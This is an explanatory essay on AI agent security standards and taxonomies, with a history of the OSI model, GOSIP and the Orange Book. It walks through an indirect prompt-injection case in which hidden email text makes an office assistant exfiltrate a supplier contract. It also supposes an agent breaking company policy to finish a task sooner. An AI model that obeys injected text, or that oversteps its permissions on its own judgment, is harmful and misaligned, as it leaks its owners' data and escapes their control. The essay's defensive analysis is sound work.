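# How reference architectures and taxonomies shape security standards for AI agents

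## Layers, taxonomies and standards

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, usually with some memory. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle correspondence. An agent that can act through its owner's accounts can also do damage through them, and governments, industry groups and standards organisations have begun to write security requirements for agents. Before anyone can write a requirement, someone has to define the parts of an agent and the kinds of things that go wrong with them.

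Two kinds of document record those decisions. A taxonomy is a set of named categories for sorting risks, attacks or failures. A reference architecture is a standard picture of a system's parts and how they connect, which engineers use to design, compare or assess real systems. Engineers call the more abstract pictures reference models. Many of them arrange the parts in layers, each with its own function and a defined interface to the layers next to it.

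### An office assistant and its parts

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the company's files, remembers past sessions and sends messages. Such products are now ordinary. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from NIST, the US government's standards institute, already listed managing emails and calendars among the things agents do. The company's assistant has seven parts.

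- The model is the language model itself. It takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool.
- The instructions are standing text from the developer and the company, which the software places in front of the model at every step.
- Memory holds notes from earlier sessions, which the software stores and later loads back into the prompt.
- Tools are the programs the model can call: here a mail reader, a file search and a function that sends messages. Each runs with some set of permissions.
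- Connections to other agents let the assistant hand over work, for example to a scheduling agent at a supplier.
- Hosting covers the servers, networks and login credentials on which the rest depends.
- Monitoring consists of the logs and alerts, and of the people who look at them.

Other documents divide the same system differently. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides an agent into a model, tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It does not list hosting or monitoring as components, although it gives plenty of advice on both. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent as having two parts, at least one generative model and "scaffolding software"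 that equips it with tools. This definition does not name memory separately, so anyone who wants to write a rule about memory has to introduce the term first.

### What can go wrong with it

A stranger emails an employee about an invoice. Below the signature, white text on a white background contains an instruction to find the latest supplier contract and send it to a given address. The employee asks the AI assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The software puts the stranger's text into the same prompt as the company's instructions and the employee's request. The model then generates a file search, followed by a call to the sending tool, which sends the contract outside the company.

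This is prompt injection, an attack in which an agent obeys instructions in text that it should treat only as data. Specialists call this version indirect because the attacker never touches the assistant and only writes text that it will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the attack is so hard to stop. In SQL injection, a much older attack, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

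David C concludes that a complete fix for prompt injection may never come, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The practical advice is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the model can do when that happens.

That advice depends on knowing where the trust boundaries lie. A trust boundary is a point where data or instructions pass between parts of a system that its owner trusts to different degrees. The assistant has one where outside mail enters the prompt and another where the model's output reaches the sending tool. Memory adds a less obvious one, because a note the assistant saved while reading a hostile mail can look like its own record when it returns the next day. Ordinary software can enforce a rule at each of these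 points, but nothing enforces one inside the prompt, so the designer has to place the barrier around the tools. David C relays a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, the assistant could not search the company's files while handling a stranger's mail. This would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent much of the work the company bought the assistant to do, such as answering a customer's question from the customer's file.

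A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard whose presence someone can check. If the mail server holds every attachment to an unknown address until a person approves it, an auditor can read the configuration and send a test message. A sentence in the instructions that tells the model to ignore commands in mail is harder to classify, because the auditor can confirm that the sentence is there but not that it will work. In January 2026 NIST asked companies and researchers how they secure agents, through a request in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2026). The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one layer of deterministic enforcement outside the model, meaning a mechanism that applies the same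 rule every time. Two policy groups, FAI and CSET, rejected the model's own refusal as a control and pointed to attacks that adapt to a defence and get past it more than 90% of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still recommend injection filters and a clear hierarchy of instructions, but they present input filtering as a partial mitigation and tell organisations never to rely on a single mechanism.

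### One theft in four kinds of document

The stolen contract looks different depending on which kind of document an investigator opens.

In a taxonomy, the theft is an instance of a type. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft attack taxonomy from NIST (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. It would class the theft as an attack on a system already in use, by someone who wanted confidential data, could plant text where the agent would read it, and needed little knowledge of how the agent worked. The Australian-led guidance instead sorts risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The theft fits at least two of these, because the agencies discuss prompt injection under behaviour but put their example of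 an email assistant with write access to any inbox under privilege. Both choices are defensible, but a security team that files the theft under behaviour will probably look at filters and the model's training, while one that files it under privilege will remove permissions.

A reference architecture represents the theft as a route through the system, from an external data source to the model and then to a tool. It shows where a barrier could have been placed, but not who the attacker was or what they wanted.

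A control catalogue lists safeguards, often under codes that other documents can cite, and the theft appears in it as a missing entry. In voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise limiting an agent's access to what its tasks require, a principle security engineers call least privilege. They attach the code PR.AA-05 to this advice, which refers to an item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security outcomes.

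A standard states requirements that someone can check. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, contains one that closely fits the case. Under provision 5.1.2-6, developers and operators "shall ensure" that an AI system has only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and that someone has assessed the risk of granting them. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An assessor would ask for the assistant's list of permissions and for the risk assessment. The company would fail if the assistant could send files to any address and nobody had considered why it needed to. This work is called conformity assessment, which means checking a product or organisation against the requirements of a standard. The organisation can do it alone or bring in an outside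 body.

Other provisions are much harder to check. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines broadly enough to cover the hidden line in the mail. But if David C is right that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, it is unclear what evidence would satisfy an assessor. ETSI's list of definitions includes neither "agent" nor "prompt injection", and the attacks it names as examples for threat modelling (data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference) concern a model's training data rather than the mail an agent reads.

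Definitions also determine which incidents people count. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the name US federal agencies have used for AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026. Such an incident requires significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. A footnote classes actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. The stolen contract would therefore be a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If the assistant had sent out the same contract against company policy to finish a task sooner, with no hidden line of white text in the email, the event could count as a control incident. The company's logs may look identical in both cases until somebody finds the hidden line.

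The theft is also an example of a cross-layer failure, which has causes in two or more layers and so can go undetected when each layer is checked alone. The mail filter finds no malware because the message contains none. The model carries out a clearly worded request, as it did in testing. The sending tool uses valid credentials, and the log shows a routine message from a trusted account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that analysing agents component by component is insufficient because the risk often arises from interactions. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an organisation wants to avoid and works back to the interactions that could cause them.

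### Who writes standards, and whom they bind

Public agencies, membership organisations and volunteer groups all write documents that people in the field loosely call standards, but these bodies have considerably different powers.

| Body | What it is | Whom its documents bind |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | An international federation of national standards bodies | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
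| ETSI | A European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology, with many companies among its members | National standards bodies, which must adopt its European Standards; companies only through law or contract |
| CEN-CENELEC | Two allied European organisations of national standards bodies and committees | As for ETSI |
| NIST | A US government agency that publishes guidelines, frameworks and some standards | Federal agencies, in the case of its Federal Information Processing Standards; its guidelines are voluntary for companies |
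| IETF | An open body of engineers who write the internet's technical protocols | Nobody, though a product that ignores the protocols may not work with others |
| OWASP | A non-profit foundation whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security | Nobody |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A non-profit industry association that publishes guidance and lists of controls | Only companies that accept its terms, for example in a contract or certification |

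ETSI's European AI standard is binding only on national standards bodies, and companies remain free to ignore it. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations voted to approve the standard. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

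### How categories gain force

Categories in a voluntary document can still come to govern what companies do. People use them as a shared vocabulary and to divide work among committees, teams and vendors. Buyers and auditors turn them into checklists, and lawmakers cite them.

Vocabulary spreads most easily, because borrowing a term takes no effort. NIST (2026), announcing its draft taxonomy on 9 November, wrote that the taxonomy should inform other standards by "establishing a common language", and the draft has an index of attacks on agents so that other authors can cite single entries. Such citations make influence traceable. ETSI cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's material and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE. It lists them all as informative references, so a company can conform to the standard without reading them. Where two documents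 only use similar categories, influence is plausible at best. Sometimes the wording shows which document a standard drew on. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association, the standard builds on guidelines from British and American agencies and on a UK government code of practice. ETSI's definition of "end-users" still mentions what "the voluntary Code" expects, a phrase that makes sense only in the older document.

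Categories divide work because someone must be responsible for each one. The OSI model, a 1984 description of computer networking in seven layers, gave standards committees a way to split up their task. ETSI divides work by role, and assigns primary responsibility for most of its principles to developers, system operators or data custodians, the people who control the data. For the office assistant, a company that both adapts and runs the software holds two of these roles and has both sets of duties. Vendors also group themselves along such lines. In the replies to NIST that the Technology Policy Institute summarises, a large cluster of respondents, including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare, wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities. Okta sells identity management, and a standard with a separate chapter on agent identity would also define a market for such products, though Okta's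 argument may still be sound.

Buyers and auditors need a checklist, and a list of categories is almost one already. Large buyers often write a profile, which selects options from a broader standard for one class of buyer or use, and put it into their contracts. ETSI encourages this practice by saying that a developer or operator working with an external provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider also follows the standard. A firm that never chose the standard may therefore have to meet it as a condition of sale. ETSI has also published a companion document on how to assess conformity. However, risks missing from a list can get no attention, and the lists may lag behind the technology. The Australian-led guidance recommends the OWASP and MITRE taxonomies for threat modelling, but warns that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE's ATLAS concentrate on language models and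 may miss attacks specific to agents.

Categories have the most force when they are backed by law. A statute or purchasing rule can make a standard compulsory by naming it. The European Union more often uses harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one of these European standards, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law it covers. Companies may prove compliance another way, but following the standard is usually safer, and its categories then shape what they build. A European Standard does not get this status automatically. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian edition of ETSI's text, came into force on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no directive or regulation. ETSI mentions the EU's AI Act only to match its own roles to the Act's. A developer can be a "provider" under the Act, and a system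 operator can be a "deployer".

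## The OSI model and the government purchasing rule behind it

In the late 1980s the United States and several European governments told their agencies to buy computer networks that followed a single reference architecture, the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model. It divides communication into seven layers. Committees then wrote protocols, or sets of rules for exchanging data, for each layer. Most of those protocols are rare today, but engineers still use OSI's layer numbers to describe the parts of a network.

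### Seven layers and many committees

In the 1970s, computer makers designed networks for their own machines. Boland (1989) recalls in *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile Users' Guide*, a manual for US federal buyers, that engineers had to develop a special interface between any two machines. Ten kinds of machine would therefore need 45 interfaces, and twenty would need 190. With a common standard, each kind needs only one.

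Engineers broadly agreed on packet switching, which cuts data into blocks and sends each block separately across a shared network, but they disagreed about whether the network should keep a record of each exchange. In French engineer Louis Pouzin's connectionless design, every packet carries its full destination address, and the network keeps no record of who is communicating with whom. In the alternative, a virtual circuit, the sender sets up a path before any data moves, and the switches along the path store it until the exchange ends. IBM and the telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which resembled telephone calls and suited their existing businesses.

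The historian Andrew Russell tells this story in *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013). In 1975 a group of researchers proposed a connectionless protocol to CCITT, the international telephone standards committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Vint Cerf, who had chaired the group, left to develop the internet's protocols at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Many of the others backed a 1977 British proposal for a new committee at ISO, which they expected to be more open to Pouzin's connectionless design. The proposal was also meant to help smaller firms compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies by creating common standards.

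ISO chose Charles Bachman, an American database expert, to chair the committee. Bachman took the idea of layers partly from IBM's network architecture, which connected terminals to a central computer, but his design connected computers to one another as equals. He started with the reference model and left the protocols for later. This let ISO assign different layers to different committees, each of which could write its own standards as long as it respected the interfaces with neighbouring layers.

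Developing OSI required many meetings. Dozens of delegates from ten countries came to the first plenary in February 1978, and every standard had to go through four stages of drafting. That year, Bachman asked whether anyone could imagine ten computer companies, ten telephone companies and the experts of ten nations agreeing on anything in the foreseeable future.

They did agree on the model, which ISO published as ISO 7498 in 1984. (Russell also gives 1984, although the timeline beside the article has May 1983.) The two camps compromised on the dispute between connectionless packets and virtual circuits by including both. Layering made this compromise easy to write down, because each option could have its own protocols inside the same layer. But Cerf and Mills (1990) point out in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* that some of the choices OSI allowed were incompatible. A buyer could therefore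 end up with two products that both followed the standards but couldn't exchange data.

### One file, down and up the layers

Suppose that in 1991 a clerk at one US federal agency sends a budget file to another agency over OSI protocols. The sending computer works from the top layer down.

- Application (layer 7): the file-transfer program asks the distant computer to create a file with a given name, then supplies the contents.
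- Presentation (layer 6): the two computers may store letters and numbers differently, so this software converts the data into an encoding that both can read.
- Session (layer 5): this software organises the exchange and can insert checkpoints, from which an interrupted transfer can resume.
- Transport (layer 4): the data leaves in numbered pieces, and the computer sends again any piece that the other end does not acknowledge.
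- Network (layer 3): each piece gets the addresses of the sending and receiving computers, which makes it a packet that routers can forward.
- Data link (layer 2): the packet goes into a frame for the first link of the journey, with a check value that reveals damaged bits.
- Physical (layer 1): the network card turns the frame into voltages on a cable.

At most of these steps, the software adds a header to what it received from the layer above, so the file ends up behind several headers. The first router removes the outer frame, reads the network address and puts the packet into a new frame for the next link, which may be a leased telephone line instead of an office cable. A router uses only the lowest three layers, so it can forward the packet without reading the part of the budget inside.

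At the receiving end, the layers work in reverse order. Each one reads and removes the header that the same layer added at the sending end, until the file-transfer program receives the contents and writes them to disk. Boland lists the principles behind this arrangement: each layer has a well-defined function, little information crosses the boundaries between layers, and engineers can change one layer without changing its neighbours. For example, the agency could replace its cabling and keep its file-transfer program.

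The boundaries between the upper layers proved less useful than those between the lower ones. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), which set purchasing requirements for agencies, advises thinking of layers 5, 6 and 7 as "an integral package" for each application. The three layers had separate standards, but an agency needed them together.

### A rule for buyers

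At the start of the 1980s, two US government agencies supported incompatible transport protocols. The Defense Department had standardised TCP, which with its companion protocol IP does roughly the work of OSI's transport and network layers. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, had helped ISO develop a rival protocol, TP-4. In May 1983 the two agencies asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to resolve the conflict.

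According to the National Research Council's *Executive Summary of the NRC Report on Transport Protocols* (1985), TCP and TP-4 were functionally equivalent, and neither had a significant security advantage. TCP was more mature. All of ARPA's network had used it since January 1983, while TP-4 had not yet run in any large operational system. The council's committee nevertheless advised the Defense Department to accept TP-4 alongside TCP and then move toward using TP-4 alone.

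The committee favored TP-4 mainly for economic reasons. Its members expected the rest of the world to adopt TP-4 and estimated that commercial products would cut the department's marginal costs by 30 to 80 percent. A majority wanted to accept TP-4 at once, while a minority wanted a demonstration first, lasting at most eighteen months. The committee also considered keeping TCP and deferring any decision, which it called the least risky option, but did not recommend this. Three of the ten regular members worked for Digital, Honeywell and IBM, which Russell counts among the companies heavily invested in OSI, though university network researchers also served.

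The members warned that the department's commitment to TCP networks would grow by 50 to 100 percent within eighteen months if it waited, and that a hasty conversion later would be very expensive. The Pentagon accepted the advice in principle. *The Department of Defense*, from History of Computer Communications, recounts that Assistant Secretary Donald Latham wanted OSI standards in use as rapidly as possible wherever they could meet military needs, but noted that nobody yet sold OSI products.

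The purchasing rule followed in 1988 as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 146, which set out the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP). Accounts of the rule give different dates because it came into force in stages. The Department of Defense's *Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (1988), a memorandum to the armed services, cites a Federal Register notice of 24 August 1988. *GOSIP Overview* gives 15 February 1989 as the date the standard was adopted and 15 August 1990 as the date enforcement began. NIST confirms that agencies had to cite the original protocols in solicitations and contracts from 15 August 1990.

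GOSIP made the choices that the ISO committees had avoided. Agencies had to buy TP-4 and a connectionless network protocol, so that any two government systems would have a common way to move data. They could run these protocols over several kinds of local and wide-area network. The first version covered two applications, electronic mail and file transfer. The 1991 version added remote terminals and restored virtual circuits as an option.

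The rule was narrower than later accounts suggest. Its text covers networking products and services whose functions match those in the profile, whereas Russell writes that it applied to all computers that agencies bought after August 1990. Cerf and Mills wrote their explanation partly to correct the belief that agencies had to abandon their existing networks that August. The rule did not apply to installed equipment, agency heads could grant waivers, and NIST could not enforce it. Agencies could also buy other protocols for the same network. The Defense Department's memorandum makes OSI the "sole mandatory" set of protocols from August 1990 but lets the military services keep buying the department's own protocols as well. An agency could therefore buy OSI software to comply and keep using TCP/IP.

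European governments took a similar course. In December 1986 the Council of the European Communities adopted Decision 87/95/EEC, which told member states to refer to European and international standards when they bought information technology. Britain's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency published its own GOSIP in 1988. That year the agency also began work with France and West Germany on a common European Procurement Handbook for Open Systems, which appeared in 1990.

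The US requirement lasted less than five years. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2*, a NIST notice in the Federal Register of 15 May 1995, announced a revision that freed agencies from having to specify GOSIP. The 1991 text said that agencies "shall" use GOSIP, while the revision said that they "should" use open, voluntary standards, such as the OSI protocols or the TCP/IP protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

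### Why the protocols lost and the vocabulary survived

Russell puts most of the blame for OSI's failure on the way its supporters organised the work. ISO's rules let any interested party take part, so companies with opposed interests could slow the work or add options to it. Delegates even argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, received a standing ovation at a European meeting for a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" Price also worked against OSI, because manufacturers had to buy paper copies of its standards from ISO, whereas anyone could implement TCP/IP for free. ARPA had also paid programmers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems.

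Some of the people who had built the internet thought this account gave too much weight to committees. Chiappa (2013), writing on an internet history mailing list, called the article pretty accurate but argued that TCP/IP's head start mattered a great deal. People join a network to reach other people, so a network of 1,000 machines is more attractive than a network of 50, however elegant the protocols, and each new arrival makes the larger network more attractive to the next. In Chiappa's account, most users neither knew nor cared how the IETF's procedures compared with ISO's.

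Evidence from the 1980s supports the objection. The National Research Council's committee found TCP in wide use when TP-4 was still experimental. According to History of Computer Communications, Barton Burstein, a marketing manager at the network company Ungermann-Bass, estimated in 1987 that TCP/IP had five to six times as many customers and vendors as OSI. Crocker (2013), who managed the development of commercial software for both, recalled asking customers what help they needed to move from TCP to OSI. The customers, including ISO itself, replied that they needed help moving the other way.

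OSI's slow committees and the internet's head start probably reinforced each other, since every year of delay let the internet's installed base grow. According to Crocker, both communities had capable engineers with long and differing lists of requirements. OSI's committees tried to satisfy every requirement, while the internet's engineers delivered what the lists had in common and extended it once they had some experience. OSI's decision to keep both connectionless packets and virtual circuits fits this description.

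Government support alone does not explain why TCP/IP prevailed over OSI, because both had it. ARPA ran the network whose protocols it wanted to change. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the old protocol there, and contractors who had not adopted TCP/IP lost their connection. GOSIP governed only what agencies bought, so they could leave OSI software unused and stay connected.

Hostility between the two camps also played a part, though how much is disputed. In 1992 the internet's leaders proposed replacing IP with OSI's connectionless network protocol, and the engineers revolted. Russell presents the revolt as prejudice against anything from OSI. Crocker, who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. In his view, the protocol had a reasonable chance, and the engineers were angry at the leaders for choosing it before the community had finished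 comparing the candidates.

OSI's vocabulary was easier to adopt than its protocols. A protocol works only if the other end runs it too, but an engineer can call a router a "layer 3" device without anybody else changing their equipment. The model was also useful for teaching, and Andrew Tanenbaum organised the textbook *Computer Networks* (1981) around the seven layers before ISO had finished standardising them. Vendors now sell "layer 7" firewalls, which inspect the contents of web requests, for networks that have no separate session or presentation layer. Some modern layer models of AI agents cite OSI as a precedent.

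A few of the technologies survived too. Large internet providers still use IS-IS, a routing protocol that came out of OSI. Web browsers use certificates to check the identity of sites, and those certificates are in the X.509 format, which ISO and CCITT developed for OSI's directory service. Engineers could adopt either one without the rest of the OSI protocols.

### Security, assigned to layers

The 1984 model contained no security architecture. ISO added one in 1989 as ISO 7498-2, and CCITT issued essentially the same text in 1991 as Recommendation X.800. The standard separates security services, such as keeping data confidential, from the mechanisms that provide them, such as encryption. It defines fourteen services in five groups and includes a table showing which layers may offer each one.

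| Security service | Layers that may provide it |
|---|---|
| Authentication of the other party or of the data's origin | Network, transport, application |
| Access control | Network, transport, application |
| Confidentiality of everything sent over a connection | All except session |
| Confidentiality of selected fields | Presentation, application |
| Concealment of traffic patterns | Physical, network, application |
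| Detection of altered data, with recovery | Transport, application |
| Proof that a party sent or received data (non-repudiation) | Application |

The choice of layer changes what a service protects. If the clerk's agency encrypts each link separately, a wiretapper can't read the budget file from the cable, but every router decrypts it before passing it on. Transport encryption protects the file from the routers but leaves it readable on the receiving computer. Application encryption can keep it secret until a particular program opens it. The standard allowed services at more than one layer but advised designers to limit duplication and keep the layers independent.

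An assessor can use such a table to check which services each layer provides and by what mechanism. However, the standard explicitly covers only communication between systems, and excludes the security measures needed inside them unless those affect communication. All fourteen services could work correctly while a thief sends a file from an employee's own computer. The table also has no entry for what a program does with text after receiving it, so the services could work correctly during the contract theft in the office-assistant example too. The hidden instruction could arrive in an authenticated, encrypted and unaltered message, and the assistant could send the contract out in another.

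Although GOSIP was the most forceful document in OSI's history, it did not require US buyers to ask for any of these services. In the 1991 version, NIST describes the security section as optional and as a "placeholder" for later specifications. The section mainly specified a format for labelling packets with a classification level, and an agency that wanted this had to request it explicitly.

### The case against strict layering

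A table of services by layer encourages designers to assign each function to one layer and then rely on it, which is risky. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argued that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends. They wrote that a lower layer may offer a partial version, but only to improve performance.

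Their main example is a file transfer much like the clerk's. The sending computer may misread the file from its disk. Software at either end may make a mistake while copying the data, a memory fault may change bits, the network may lose or damage packets, and either computer may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network removes only the network errors. To catch the others, the receiving computer has to read the finished file back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number computed from the contents) and compare it with the sender's. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. Since this check also catches network errors, making the network perfectly reliable does not make the result any more correct.

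Saltzer and colleagues had seen the mistake at MIT. Its networks checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined one network to another, and programmers assumed that this made their data safe. But the check did not protect data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it handled. Over time it corrupted the source files of an operating system, even though the data passed the check on each hop, and the files' owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings.

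Reliability in the lower layers can still save time. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred, independently, and a file needs 1,000 packets. The chance that all of them arrive is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so a program that repeated the whole transfer after each failure would practically never finish. It makes sense for the transport layer to resend only the lost packets. How much reliability a lower layer should provide is therefore a performance tradeoff, and the application still has to do the final check.

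The paper applies the same reasoning to encryption. If the network encrypts the data, users must trust it with their keys, the data is exposed between the network software and the application, and the application still has to check that the message is authentic. Saltzer and colleagues objected to the belief that once a layer has a function, the layers above don't need to handle it, but they did not object to layering itself.

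The IETF later published a broader criticism in Randy Bush and David Meyer's *Some Internet Architectural Guidelines and Philosophy* (RFC 3439, 2002), which has a section headed "Layering Considered Harmful". Bush and Meyer noted that one layer may repeat another's work, as when both a link and the transport protocol recover lost data. Several layers may need the same information, such as the time or the largest permitted packet, and a layer may need information from two levels down that the layer in between hides. They concluded from network operators' experience that adding layers often increases complexity and running costs.

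Wireless networks made the problem of hidden information measurable. TCP gets no direct information about the links beneath it, so its designers used lost packets as a sign of the links' condition. On a cable, nearly all losses come from overfull routers, so the sender should slow down after a loss. A radio link also loses packets to noise, and the sender should then resend them at the same speed. Traditional TCP could not distinguish the two cases, so it slowed down in both.

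Matthew Mathis and colleagues, in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm* (1997), derived an estimate of the cost. For packets carrying S bits, a round-trip time of T seconds and a fraction p of packets lost, the sending rate is roughly

1.22 × S / (T × √p).

With 1,460-byte packets, a round trip of a tenth of a second and one packet lost in 10,000, this gives about 14 million bits a second. If noise raises the losses to one in a hundred, the rate falls to about 1.4 million, even on an idle link that could carry a hundred times as much. Newer versions of TCP behave differently, but for years this was a practical problem, because the link layer had information that the transport layer needed and the interface between them had no way to pass it on.

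One remedy was to let the link layer use information from a higher layer. In *A Comparison of Mechanisms for Improving TCP Performance over Wireless Links* (1997), Hari Balakrishnan and colleagues compared several methods and got very good results from a base station that reads TCP headers. The base station keeps copies of packets on their way to the wireless device and resends lost ones itself, usually before the distant sender reacts. Reading the headers breaks the rule that lower layers ignore what they carry. It also conflicts with encryption at the network layer, one of the options in ISO's table, because the base station cannot read an encrypted TCP header.

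By the early 2000s researchers were publishing many such cross-layer designs for wireless networks. In *A Cautionary Perspective on Cross-Layer Design* (2005), Vikas Kawadia and P. R. Kumar accepted that a design that ignores layer boundaries can perform better in the short term. They were concerned about what happens when several such designs run together, and about the people who have to maintain the result.

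In one of their simulations, the radio software raised its transmission speed when the signal was strong and lowered it when the signal was weak, while the routing software above it looked for the path with the fewest hops. Each design is reasonable by itself, but a path with fewer hops has longer hops, and the weaker signals over them made the radio slow down. Throughput could be lower than with no speed adjustment at all. Another simulation adjusted transmission power at the bottom layer according to TCP's performance at the top. Changes in power altered which devices could reach one another, which altered TCP's performance and then the power again, so the network could keep swinging between good and bad states.

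Both simulations show cross-layer failures, but Kawadia and Kumar chose them to illustrate the danger, so the results do not establish how often such failures occur in practice. Their point about maintenance needs less evidence. If the radio software depends on details of routing and the routing depends on details of TCP, an engineer cannot replace one without studying the others, and the layers lose the independence that let Bachman's committees work separately.

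They advised treating every cross-layer connection as a change to the whole system. A designer should draw a graph of the quantities that the protocols adjust, with an arrow wherever one affects another, and look for loops. The designer can sometimes keep a loop stable by making one part adjust much more slowly than the other. The graph crosses layer boundaries, so the designer needs to know how every protocol behaves, including those that other teams wrote.

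## The Orange Book and security classes as a condition of purchase

GOSIP specified which network protocols US agencies had to buy, but left security as a placeholder. The government already had a separate standard for the security of the computers themselves, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985). The department first published it in 1983, and it became known as the Orange Book after its cover. It sorts operating systems into seven classes, from D to A1. A government centre tested commercial products and published each one's class, so a buyer could ask for "C2" without knowing how to test for it.

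### Secrets on a shared computer

In the late 1960s, the US military began to run several people's work on one computer at the same time. Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which wanted to plan its unclassified flights and its few secret ones on one mainframe that people without a security clearance could also use. In 1970 an expert panel reported that nobody could yet build such a system safely.

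In 1972 another panel proposed a design centred on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to information against the security policy, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough for people to analyse completely. The Air Force tried to build one into the Multics operating system, but the project lost its funding in 1976. A few years later Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the strategy. The department would publish criteria and evaluate products that computer companies already sold, instead of paying contractors for special systems.

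The criteria distinguish discretionary access control, in which users decide who may read their files, from mandatory access control. Under mandatory control, the system gives every file a classification label and every user a clearance, and users cannot override the resulting rules.

The difference matters when a program is malicious. Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs a word processor that contains hidden hostile code. Under discretionary control, the program has all the analyst's rights, so it can copy a Top Secret report into a file that an uncleared accomplice can open. Mandatory control prevents this with two rules from a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at MITRE. A program may read only at or below its own level, and write only at or above it. The same rules would have stopped the office assistant from mailing out the supplier contract if the contract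 had a higher label than outgoing mail.

### What each class required

Each class includes the requirements of the classes below it. An early draft named a real or planned system as an example of each class, but the published version omits these examples.

| Class | Main additions | Example in the 1982 draft | Evaluators' own attack tests, and minimum time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None: the product failed to reach a higher class | None | None |
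| C1 | Passwords; users control who shares their files | Unix | 5 tests, 1 month |
| C2 | Control and logging for each individual user; clean storage | RACF and ACF2, security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 5 tests, 1 month |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory control | A modified Honeywell system, GCOS | 15 tests, 2 months |
| B2 | Formal policy model; structured design; search for hidden channels | Multics, as the Air Force used it | 15 tests, 2 months |
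| B3 | A full reference monitor | The unfinished redesign of Multics | 15 tests, 2 months |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | SCOMP, a Honeywell communications processor | 25 tests, 3 months |

A C2 system lets users grant or refuse one named person access to a file. It keeps a protected log that an administrator can use to trace logins, file openings and deletions to individuals. Under a requirement called object reuse, it also ensures that a new file never contains data from someone else's deleted file. Evaluators checked that these mechanisms worked as the manuals described and looked for obvious ways to bypass them.

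B2 required much more. Every resource that a program could reach, even indirectly, needed a label. The vendor had to supply a mathematical model of the security policy, divide the security-critical software into largely independent modules with minimal privileges, and control every change to the code and design documents. The vendor also had to search for covert channels, which carry information through something not meant for communication. For example, a Top Secret program could fill the disk to signal a 1 and free some space to signal a 0, and an unclassified program could read the signal by repeatedly trying to create a file. The vendor then had to measure or estimate how much data each channel could carry.

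These requirements combine features with assurance, or evidence that the features work. A1 requires the same features as B3 and differs only in the evidence it requires. Vendors could not make up for a missing feature with extra assurance. Marvin Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls a research system, KVM/370, that met all of A1's requirements for architecture and formal verification. It would still have received a D, because its core had no information about how individuals sharing a virtual machine controlled access to their data.

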